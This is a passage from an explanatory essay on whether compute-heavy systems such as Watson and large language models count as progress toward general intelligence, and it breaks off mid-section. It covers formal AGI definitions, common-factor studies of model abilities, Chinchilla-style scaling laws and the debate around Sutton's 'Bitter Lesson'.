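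### Should a solution have to be efficient?

In another LessWrong discussion about the resources Watson used, a participant who worked in computer vision compared two ways of recognising faces. One is to feed every measurement imaginable into 10,000 classifiers and keep the best 2,000, which may work but adds no understanding of face recognition. The other is to study how primates do it with a small brain and little power, and look for a compact method. The participant put Watson in the first category and wanted researchers to try building a question-answering system that ran on a desktop computer with 12 gigabytes of memory, when Watson had about 1,250 times as much.

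Another participant replied that this meant solving the hard problem before the easy one that leads to it. Once people understand how to do a task at all, he or she argued, smaller and cheaper versions will follow, as had already happened in chess with Deep Fritz. Aaronson (2011) had the same precedent in mind when he asked how long it would be before a Jeopardy champion could fit behind the podium. Chess also partly supports the critic, because the savings came from better methods that somebody still had to find after Deep Blue's victory.

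The critic had another reason to care about efficiency. In principle, a huge table could list a sensible reply at every point in every possible five-minute conversation. A machine using it would pass for a person, though few people would call it intelligent. No real computer could hold such a table, so a program that converses within realistic limits must be doing something cleverer, and we can be more confident of this when the machine is smaller.

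The reasoning is sound, but it counts against Watson less than the critic thought. Most of Watson's processors only made it faster, and its memory held encyclopaedias, news and other texts, not a list of replies to clues. A third participant had a different objection, that the program was so inflexible. This participant wrote that a true AI would still be impressive even if it used the combined power of every computer on the planet.

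## What would count as evidence of progress toward general intelligence?

The people in those arguments about Watson mostly agreed about what the machine had done, but disagreed about what would have impressed them. One wanted a system that ran on a desktop computer, and another wanted one that was less rigid. Researchers have proposed more exact standards for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brute force is a serious fault under some of these standards and irrelevant under others.

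### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychology and concluded that most of them describe an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

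Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 30.

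Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow. A longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but few people would call 58 the intelligent answer.

In one very simple environment, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of its last action. A short program that keeps a table of its recent actions and rewards soon learns this, but Deep Blue can't because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, and that even the crudest such program would score higher.

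Watson would do no better than Deep Blue. A program that describes Jeopardy has to contain a vast number of facts, so the formula gives the game a tiny weight, and Watson would score almost nothing on other tasks. The winning Netflix entry only fills in a table of ratings. The formula correctly rates none of these systems as general, but it doesn't help much in judging whether Watson was a step forward from Deep Blue, since both score close to zero.

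Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to develop a practical version, which they acknowledged was not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the definition's breadth but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

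Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing power out of their formula. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Slow learning does lower the score, since an agent misses rewards while it learns. But by this standard, a system that needed enormous computation to succeed in every environment would be as intelligent as one that needed little.

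### Tests based on human abilities

A more practical way to measure breadth is to start from what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. The ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

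OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both models, now well out of date, got zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results, not just the total.

Nobody has scored Watson on this scale, but it could not see or hear, and nearly all its points would come from knowledge, reading, retrieval and speed. (The speed tests include reaction time, and Watson could press a buzzer in 10 milliseconds.) Full marks in those four areas would give it 40 per cent, but it would get much less because those areas also test writing a paragraph about exercise and listing uses for a pencil. The Netflix entry would score zero.

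In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a similar framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten faculties: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same private tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

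Watson's most interesting result might be in metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own thinking. Watson estimated how likely its answers were to be right and used this to decide when to stay silent. But it could do this only for quiz clues. The framework can't yet settle whether such results are progress toward general intelligence, because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create more tests.

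The two frameworks differ over whether a system's tools should count toward its intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a search engine as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable memory. They would presumably say the same of Watson, which found nearly all its answers by searching stored text. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and ignore how it gets its results. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

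Passing a broad set of tests doesn't guarantee that a system is general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires a system to cover many areas, but not to cope with new conditions. In principle, a company could meet this definition by building a separate program for each ability and joining them. Legg and Hutter had raised the same objection to giving machines IQ tests. A set of programs for number sequences and shape puzzles might earn a respectable IQ score but be useless for anything else.

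### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a standard meant to rule out such systems. He argued that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because its makers can produce that skill by building knowledge of the task into the program, or by supplying so much training data that every new case closely resembles an old one.

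Chollet's example is a program that stores every situation it has seen and the right action for each, then treats each new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would learn nothing that helped with a different game. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

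Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that people value. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If the first has 0.1 each of built-in knowledge and experience, it scores 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If the second has 0.5 and 0.3, it scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

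Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution must differ from the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Suppose the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 is also true, this rule fails, but a program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. A task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest training solution also passes the test. As with universal intelligence, the exact values depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them.

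Watson does badly by this standard. It had half a million lines of code, which IBM wrote while studying Jeopardy clues, and its statistical model learned from thousands of old clues. Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to a system's developers as well as to the system. A particular rhyming clue may have been new to Watson, but IBM knew about such categories and had prepared a tool for them. When DeepQA moved to the TREC questions, IBM's researchers chose which parts to add. Chollet would give them credit for that, since he considers a program that merely records an engineer's solution no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it.

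The Netflix factor models had far less built-in knowledge, because they learned which qualities of films mattered from the ratings. But they needed 100 million ratings, and the hidden ratings closely resembled the training data, so their score would also be low. The final blend would score even lower, because the teams had tuned hundreds of settings for one contest. Chollet observes that winning entries on Kaggle, a website that hosts similar contests, are often too specialised to use in practice. Netflix never used the final blend in its service either.

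Chollet's formula counts data and accumulated engineering against a system, but not computation. He mentions computing time and energy only as penalties that other researchers might want to add. A program that searched through billions of possibilities could therefore score very well if it needed few examples and little advance knowledge of the task.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt is reasonable, because a scientist who learns slowly but solves a problem no one else could solve also seems intelligent. Chollet wanted his definition to give researchers a useful target, and he doesn't claim that it is the only correct one. He published it with a set of puzzles called ARC, which require only basic ideas, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry,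 so that acquired knowledge should give no advantage.

### Economic usefulness

Companies often judge AI by the work it can do. According to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't require a system to think like people or be conscious.

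An advantage of this standard is that customers bring problems that nobody chose to suit the machine. Watson clearly failed it, because it could not take over the work of a cancer specialist or a tutor, let alone most jobs. But commercial results depend on much more than ability. MD Anderson's project suffered when the hospital changed its records system, a change that would have disrupted a far more intelligent machine too.

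Profit is even weaker evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. On a smaller scale, Netflix's factor model helped run a large business for years while doing a single job. Usefulness is evidence of generality only if it extends to many kinds of work, as OpenAI's charter requires with the word "most".

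### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that a single factor, which he called g, contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers can look for a similar factor in machines, but only if they give many systems the same tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that until recently there were too few capable language models to do this.

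The usual methods look for one underlying quantity that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores. In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. With k tests, the share of the variance that one such quantity can explain is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For five unrelated tests, the share is 20 per cent. If the correlation between each pair is 0.875, it is 90 per cent.

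Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong common factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Their methods differ, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
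| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In human tests, a single general factor usually explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. A higher figure for language models doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size and reading ability rise together because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, language models differ enormously in size, and larger ones have usually learned from more text, which may be why they do better on every test.

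The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis that found several related factors rather than one. The largest, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which corresponds to about half of the variation in comprehension. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters explained only 25 per cent of the variation in the common factor. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text and computation were used to train them.

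Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most language models learn from much the same web pages, which cover the subjects of most tests, so a model that has learned more from them will score higher on many tests. In their subtitle, Ilić and Gignac ask whether the factor indicates general intelligence or "achievement", meaning acquired knowledge, but the correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

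The choice of tests matters as well, because a common factor describes only the range of tests that produced it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* takes its result partly as a sign that many popular tests measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge. The knowledge test was not among the five behind the 90 per cent figure. Chollet similarly points out that people who run well also tend to swim and jump well, but this doesn't mean that the human body can cope with the surface of Venus.

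This kind of analysis can't be run on Watson, which was a single system, or on the Netflix entries, which all did one task. The closest equivalent is DeepQA's score on TREC, a test very similar to Jeopardy, which rose by about 16 points while IBM was working on Jeopardy. Even if size explains the common factor in language models, the finding is still important because it would mean that one change improves performance on many different tests, which nobody could have said of adding another scorer to Watson.

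### Two ways to misjudge a success

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, warned against what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success is on a continuous path to human intelligence and that the rest only takes more of the same work. He compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

Chess is the standard example of a task that seemed to require general abilities but did not. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote that chess involves planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. People do use these abilities to play chess, so a machine that mastered it seemed likely to need them too. Deep Blue mastered chess with search and hand-made chess knowledge, and Chollet concludes that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". Watson looks similar in hindsight,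 because later systems kept its use of search and little else.

Dreyfus's warning can't be used to identify which successes are dead ends, and sceptics can misjudge this too. In November 2019, Chollet compared neural networks to a program that looks up stored cases. The next year, the neural network GPT-3 performed tasks that it had encountered only as descriptions or examples in a prompt. Chollet had acknowledged that methods derived from such networks might one day generalise better, but said that beating people at games could not demonstrate this.

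The opposite mistake is to stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, a chorus of critics replied, "that's not thinking". Chollet thinks the critics were often right. Skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person, who had to learn the game, but a chess program may be unable to learn anything. Deep Blue was new evidence, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of machine intelligence. But critics can make the same excuse after every success, and then no machine could ever change their minds.

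Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that AI companies now err in the other direction by trying to erase the line between machine and human intelligence. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recounts that Brockman, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No test could refute a claim about AGI understood in that way.

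Some of the disagreement comes from treating generality and level of ability as the same thing. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Watson was closer to the calculator. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, still denies that current models qualify, since he thinks a truly intelligent system would reason better than people after reading far less than they do. His objection is about efficiency, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the models are general.

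A standard is much more useful if people commit to it before they see the results. Three days after Astra's launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts too, by arguing from ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus had also co-written *A Definition of AGI*, which set out a scale a year earlier, so he and Huang could have argued about Astra's score on that.

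## Is scaling itself a general principle?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that the most general methods in AI are the ones that keep improving as more computing power becomes available. Critics who dismissed a result as brute force usually assumed that it came either from a general principle or from more resources, but Sutton thinks it can come from both.

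### Search, learning and built-in knowledge

Researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to write human knowledge of the task into it. Sutton accepts that this always helps in the short term. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and a program built around human knowledge can't do much with it, unlike one that searches or learns.

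His evidence is historical. In chess, Deep Blue's search beat methods that relied more heavily on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models that needed much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features have replaced edge and shape detectors designed by researchers.

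Sutton still saw a role for ideas. Search and learning are ideas, and he wanted researchers to look for more methods that can discover things, instead of writing their own discoveries into programs. Learning from data has worked in games, speech and vision, so it has a good claim to be a general principle.

Watson mostly belongs with the methods that lost out in Sutton's history. Its accuracy depended on hand-written scoring programs, and adding processors could only make them run faster. By 2010, new scoring programs were bringing smaller gains, which is the plateau Sutton describes. But Watson also learned from text and old clues, and language models took this further by learning what Watson's researchers had to write by hand.

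### Turning the lesson into a formula

"The Bitter Lesson" contains no measurements. Ten months later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported some, made mainly at OpenAI.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its error as a *loss*. The loss for one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average over a long text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

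Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. With plenty of data and training, the loss followed

L = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the size of the model therefore multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and the amount of compute, and some of the trends continued over more than seven powers of ten. The shape of the network mattered much less. With about the same number of parameters, a network of 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That fits Sutton's view that scale matters more than the details people like to design.

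The practical advice was to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. A developer with ten times the compute was supposed to make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this advice, and by early 2022 they had trained most of the largest models on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was wasteful. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times larger. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters. The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for these reductions in every run, which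 made training on less text look less effective than it was. Models trained with little compute therefore seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula with three terms:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

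### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. The table applies the formula to both models, using corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

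| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Error due to model size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Error due to limited text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. To match Chinchilla's predicted loss with 300 billion tokens, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters, nearly eight times as many as Gopher. Even an infinitely large model could not reach a loss below 1.9493 without more text. The larger factor models in the Netflix Prize faced a similar limit, since contestants could enlarge their models but not the set of ratings.

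The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. If a developer divides the compute well between model size and training text, the error above the floor falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.18), where C is the compute. Ten times the compute removes about a third of that error, and halving the error takes almost 50 times the compute.

Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from a better idea about how to divide computation between model size and training text. It needed much more text, but it wasn't brute force in the sense of using more computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's was equivalent to having between 1.75 and 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model.

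### How firm are the laws?

The constants in Hoffmann's formula had to be corrected. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of Hoffmann's results from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and Hoffmann's two other methods supported that figure. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The corrected constants give about 20, so the error affected the formula more than the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under three different ways of counting parameters.

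Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, companies now deliberately train smaller models on much more text than that. Training costs more than it would with a larger model, but the smaller model is cheaper each time someone uses it.

A more serious problem is that Hoffmann's formula treats size and text as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it is accurate for balanced models but drifts by several per cent when a model is very large for its text or very small for it. Increasing both together reduced the loss by more than the formula allows. Their version, developed at Meta, adds one exponent:

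L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the old formula. The new formula cut the average prediction error from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent on three of Meta's models that were larger and had trained on more text than any used in the fitting. On a similar test with another collection of models, it cut the error only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent, so its advantage at large scales is uncertain. Errors of this size matter because the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by just 1.3 per cent.

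Scaling laws also depend on careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with different settings, such as how much each training step adjusts the model. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. The laws therefore describe what well-tuned models can do, and a developer who makes a badly tuned model larger may not get the predicted gain.

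Nobody has a satisfactory theory of why the scaling laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explains the scaling laws as molecular theory explains the gas law. Until someone does, scaling is much better established as a method than as an explanation, and Chomsky's complaint about prediction without explanation still applies.

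### From better prediction to wider ability

Getting better at predicting words should make a program better at other things, the usual argument goes, because people write about almost everything and many sentences are hard to predict without some grasp of their subject. For example, to reliably continue "The train left at 9.40 and the journey took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", whatever the times, a model has to be able to add minutes to a clock time. Reducing prediction error over trillions of tokens pushes the model towards acquiring thousands of such skills, though not necessarily in the way a person would.

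Kaplan and colleagues found some early support for this. They trained models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher on these less familiar kinds of text, but the gap stayed roughly constant, so a model that improved on web pages improved about as much on books and Wikipedia.

Chinchilla provides stronger evidence, because Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher on many different tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks, it averaged 65.1 per cent against 54.4, and did worse on only four of 62. DeepMind had also changed a few details of training, so not all of the gain came from the new balance of model size and training text. Still, that new balance raised scores in history,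 medicine and law together, while a new scorer helped Watson only a little and only at one quiz.

The four subjects in which Chinchilla did worse were college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and a test of moral judgements, so better prediction did not help equally in every subject, at least at that scale.

The scaling laws cover only the loss, and scores on particular tasks are much harder to predict. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla passed that 15 months early. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse.

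Some of this irregularity may come from the experiments. One reading test showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared in another study that covered a wider range of losses. Still, a developer can know in advance roughly how well a larger model will predict text without knowing which new things it will be able to do.

A model's abilities also depend on its training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that training data is the main influence on how a lower loss on one kind of text carries over to other tasks. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss usually have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design, but this doesn't hold for models trained on different data. Scaling therefore seems to strengthen the abilities needed to predict the training text, which cover a very wide but not unlimited range.

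### Does the human ingenuity just move elsewhere?

A week after "The Bitter Lesson" appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved to places Sutton wasn't counting. Networks that recognise images work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training data, label it, and design special chips to run the finished network.

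Brooks described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to recognise a colour under different lighting, and it had not learned one from tens of millions of images. Brooks argued that collecting enough images to fix this would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly.

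He was right that scaling needs a lot of human work. The 256 combinations of settings for a small model are an example, although a computer can search through them automatically, as Sutton would recommend. But how widely human ingenuity carries over depends on where people apply it. A network design that recognises objects anywhere in a picture is useful for cats, tumours and road signs, while Watson's tool for rhyming clues was useful only for that type of clue. Sutton also acknowledged that modern vision networks build in this kind of assumption, so the two men disagree mainly about how much built-in structure is too much.

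Brooks's other main objection was to the power and money that scaling requires. He said a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts while a human brain needs 20, and that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. These are good reasons to want more efficient methods, but an inefficient method can still be general.

Sutton says that methods which use more computation are "ultimately" the most effective, but the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen objects that this could mean in 5 years or in 100. He points out that Deep Blue judged chess positions by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero program later taught itself chess from the rules alone, but Nielsen guesses that anyone who had tried its approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

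The same is true of Watson. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. If each of the 2,880 cores that IBM used for the televised match could do 30 billion operations a second, training GPT-3 on them would have taken more than 110 years. The transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, was also not published until 2017. Combining hand-built parts was a sensible way to win at Jeopardy in 2011, even though it was not how later systems such as GPT-3 were built.

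Nielsen also thinks that Sutton's examples overstate the importance of computation. Better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips to finding the prime factors of large numbers. Ordinary neural networks can hardly solve some problems in physics until people build in the right symmetries. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain why the lesson fits Watson so well, since nobody can write down equations for puns, general knowledge and common sense. It would also make the lesson a rule of thumb for certain kinds of problem, which is how Nielsen recommends using it.

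### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton is not convinced by such models. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether they were an example of the lesson. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. This is close to Brooks's point about training data. Sutton expects that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake language models, and that this will be another instance of the bitter lesson.

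His main reason is that a model trained on text learns to predict what a person would say, not what would happen. An agent that acts in the world can predict the result of an action, see the actual result and correct itself. Sutton argued that a language model in conversation gets no such correction, because nothing in its training defines a right thing to say. On this view, the floor in the scaling formula limits how well a machine can imitate human text, and reaching it would not make the machine good at achieving goals.

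Patel replied that developers can start with a language model and then train it by trial and error. By then, models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He admitted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said researchers always get locked into it in practice.

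In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton describes. He and Sutton therefore both expect learning from experience to matter most in the end, but they disagree about whether imitating people is a useful first stage. The Olympiad results suggest it can be, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers.

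The limited supply of text gives some practical support to Sutton's argument. Hoffmann estimates that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes good-quality text as an emerging bottleneck, and reports that most proposed design improvements lower the error without making it fall faster as models grow. If text runs short, developers will need another source of data, and experience is an obvious candidate.

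### Supporters and doubters

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, helped establish scaling as a strategy. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he now divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and would benefit if he is right that ideas are again the scarce resource. But Sutton could accept this history, because researchers first have to find a method worth scaling.

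The best-known evidence of wider doubt is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey formed part of a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) explains that Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's outgoing president, led the report.

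News reports changed the question slightly. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, although the survey asked about current approaches in general. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the proposal as adding computing power and data to current models. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still expect language models, combined with some new method, to lead to AGI. Patel, an optimist, holds a position close to this.

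Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Few academics can afford to train the largest models, which may make them more sceptical of scaling but also gives them less reason to promote it. The survey is a fair record of what a mostly academic group believed in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of what the newest systems can do.

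Rossi gives her reasons in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*. She thought it revealing that models could solve Olympiad problems but still fail at simple arithmetic, and she wanted to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Watson also combined learning with hand-written programs, so this would be a partial return to its approach. Sutton's history suggests that such combinations do well until a more general method catches up, but it can't show that this will always happen.

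By late 2026, the strongest public claims of success came from companies with a large stake in scaling. But neither Greg Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" nor Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived shows how much of GPT-6 Astra's ability came from scale. Among the doubters, Joscha Bach challenged scaling most directly when he complained about how much text current models need.

Researchers who use scaling laws daily are more measured. Videau and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the success of large language models "rests on their predictable and consistent improvement" with size and data. Two months later Lourie, Cho and colleagues, some of them also at Meta, complained that the laws had not yet made experiments as cheap as researchers had hoped. They noted that most of the cost of developing a model now goes on experiments rather than the final training run.

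## Why do critics say that systems built on data and compute do not generalise?

Scaling laws predict how well a model will do on text that resembles its training data. Critics of scaling accept that larger models do better on such text, but doubt that this is much evidence of how well a model will do on anything else.

### The coverage argument

Critics argue that a system trained on an enormous sample can do well by storing patterns that cover most of the cases people usually ask about. In their view, test scores overstate how well such a system will do on unfamiliar cases, because researchers take the test questions from much the same sources as the training data.

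Suppose the training data cover a share c of the test questions. If the system's accuracy is A on covered questions and B on the rest, then

score = c × A + (1 − c) × B.

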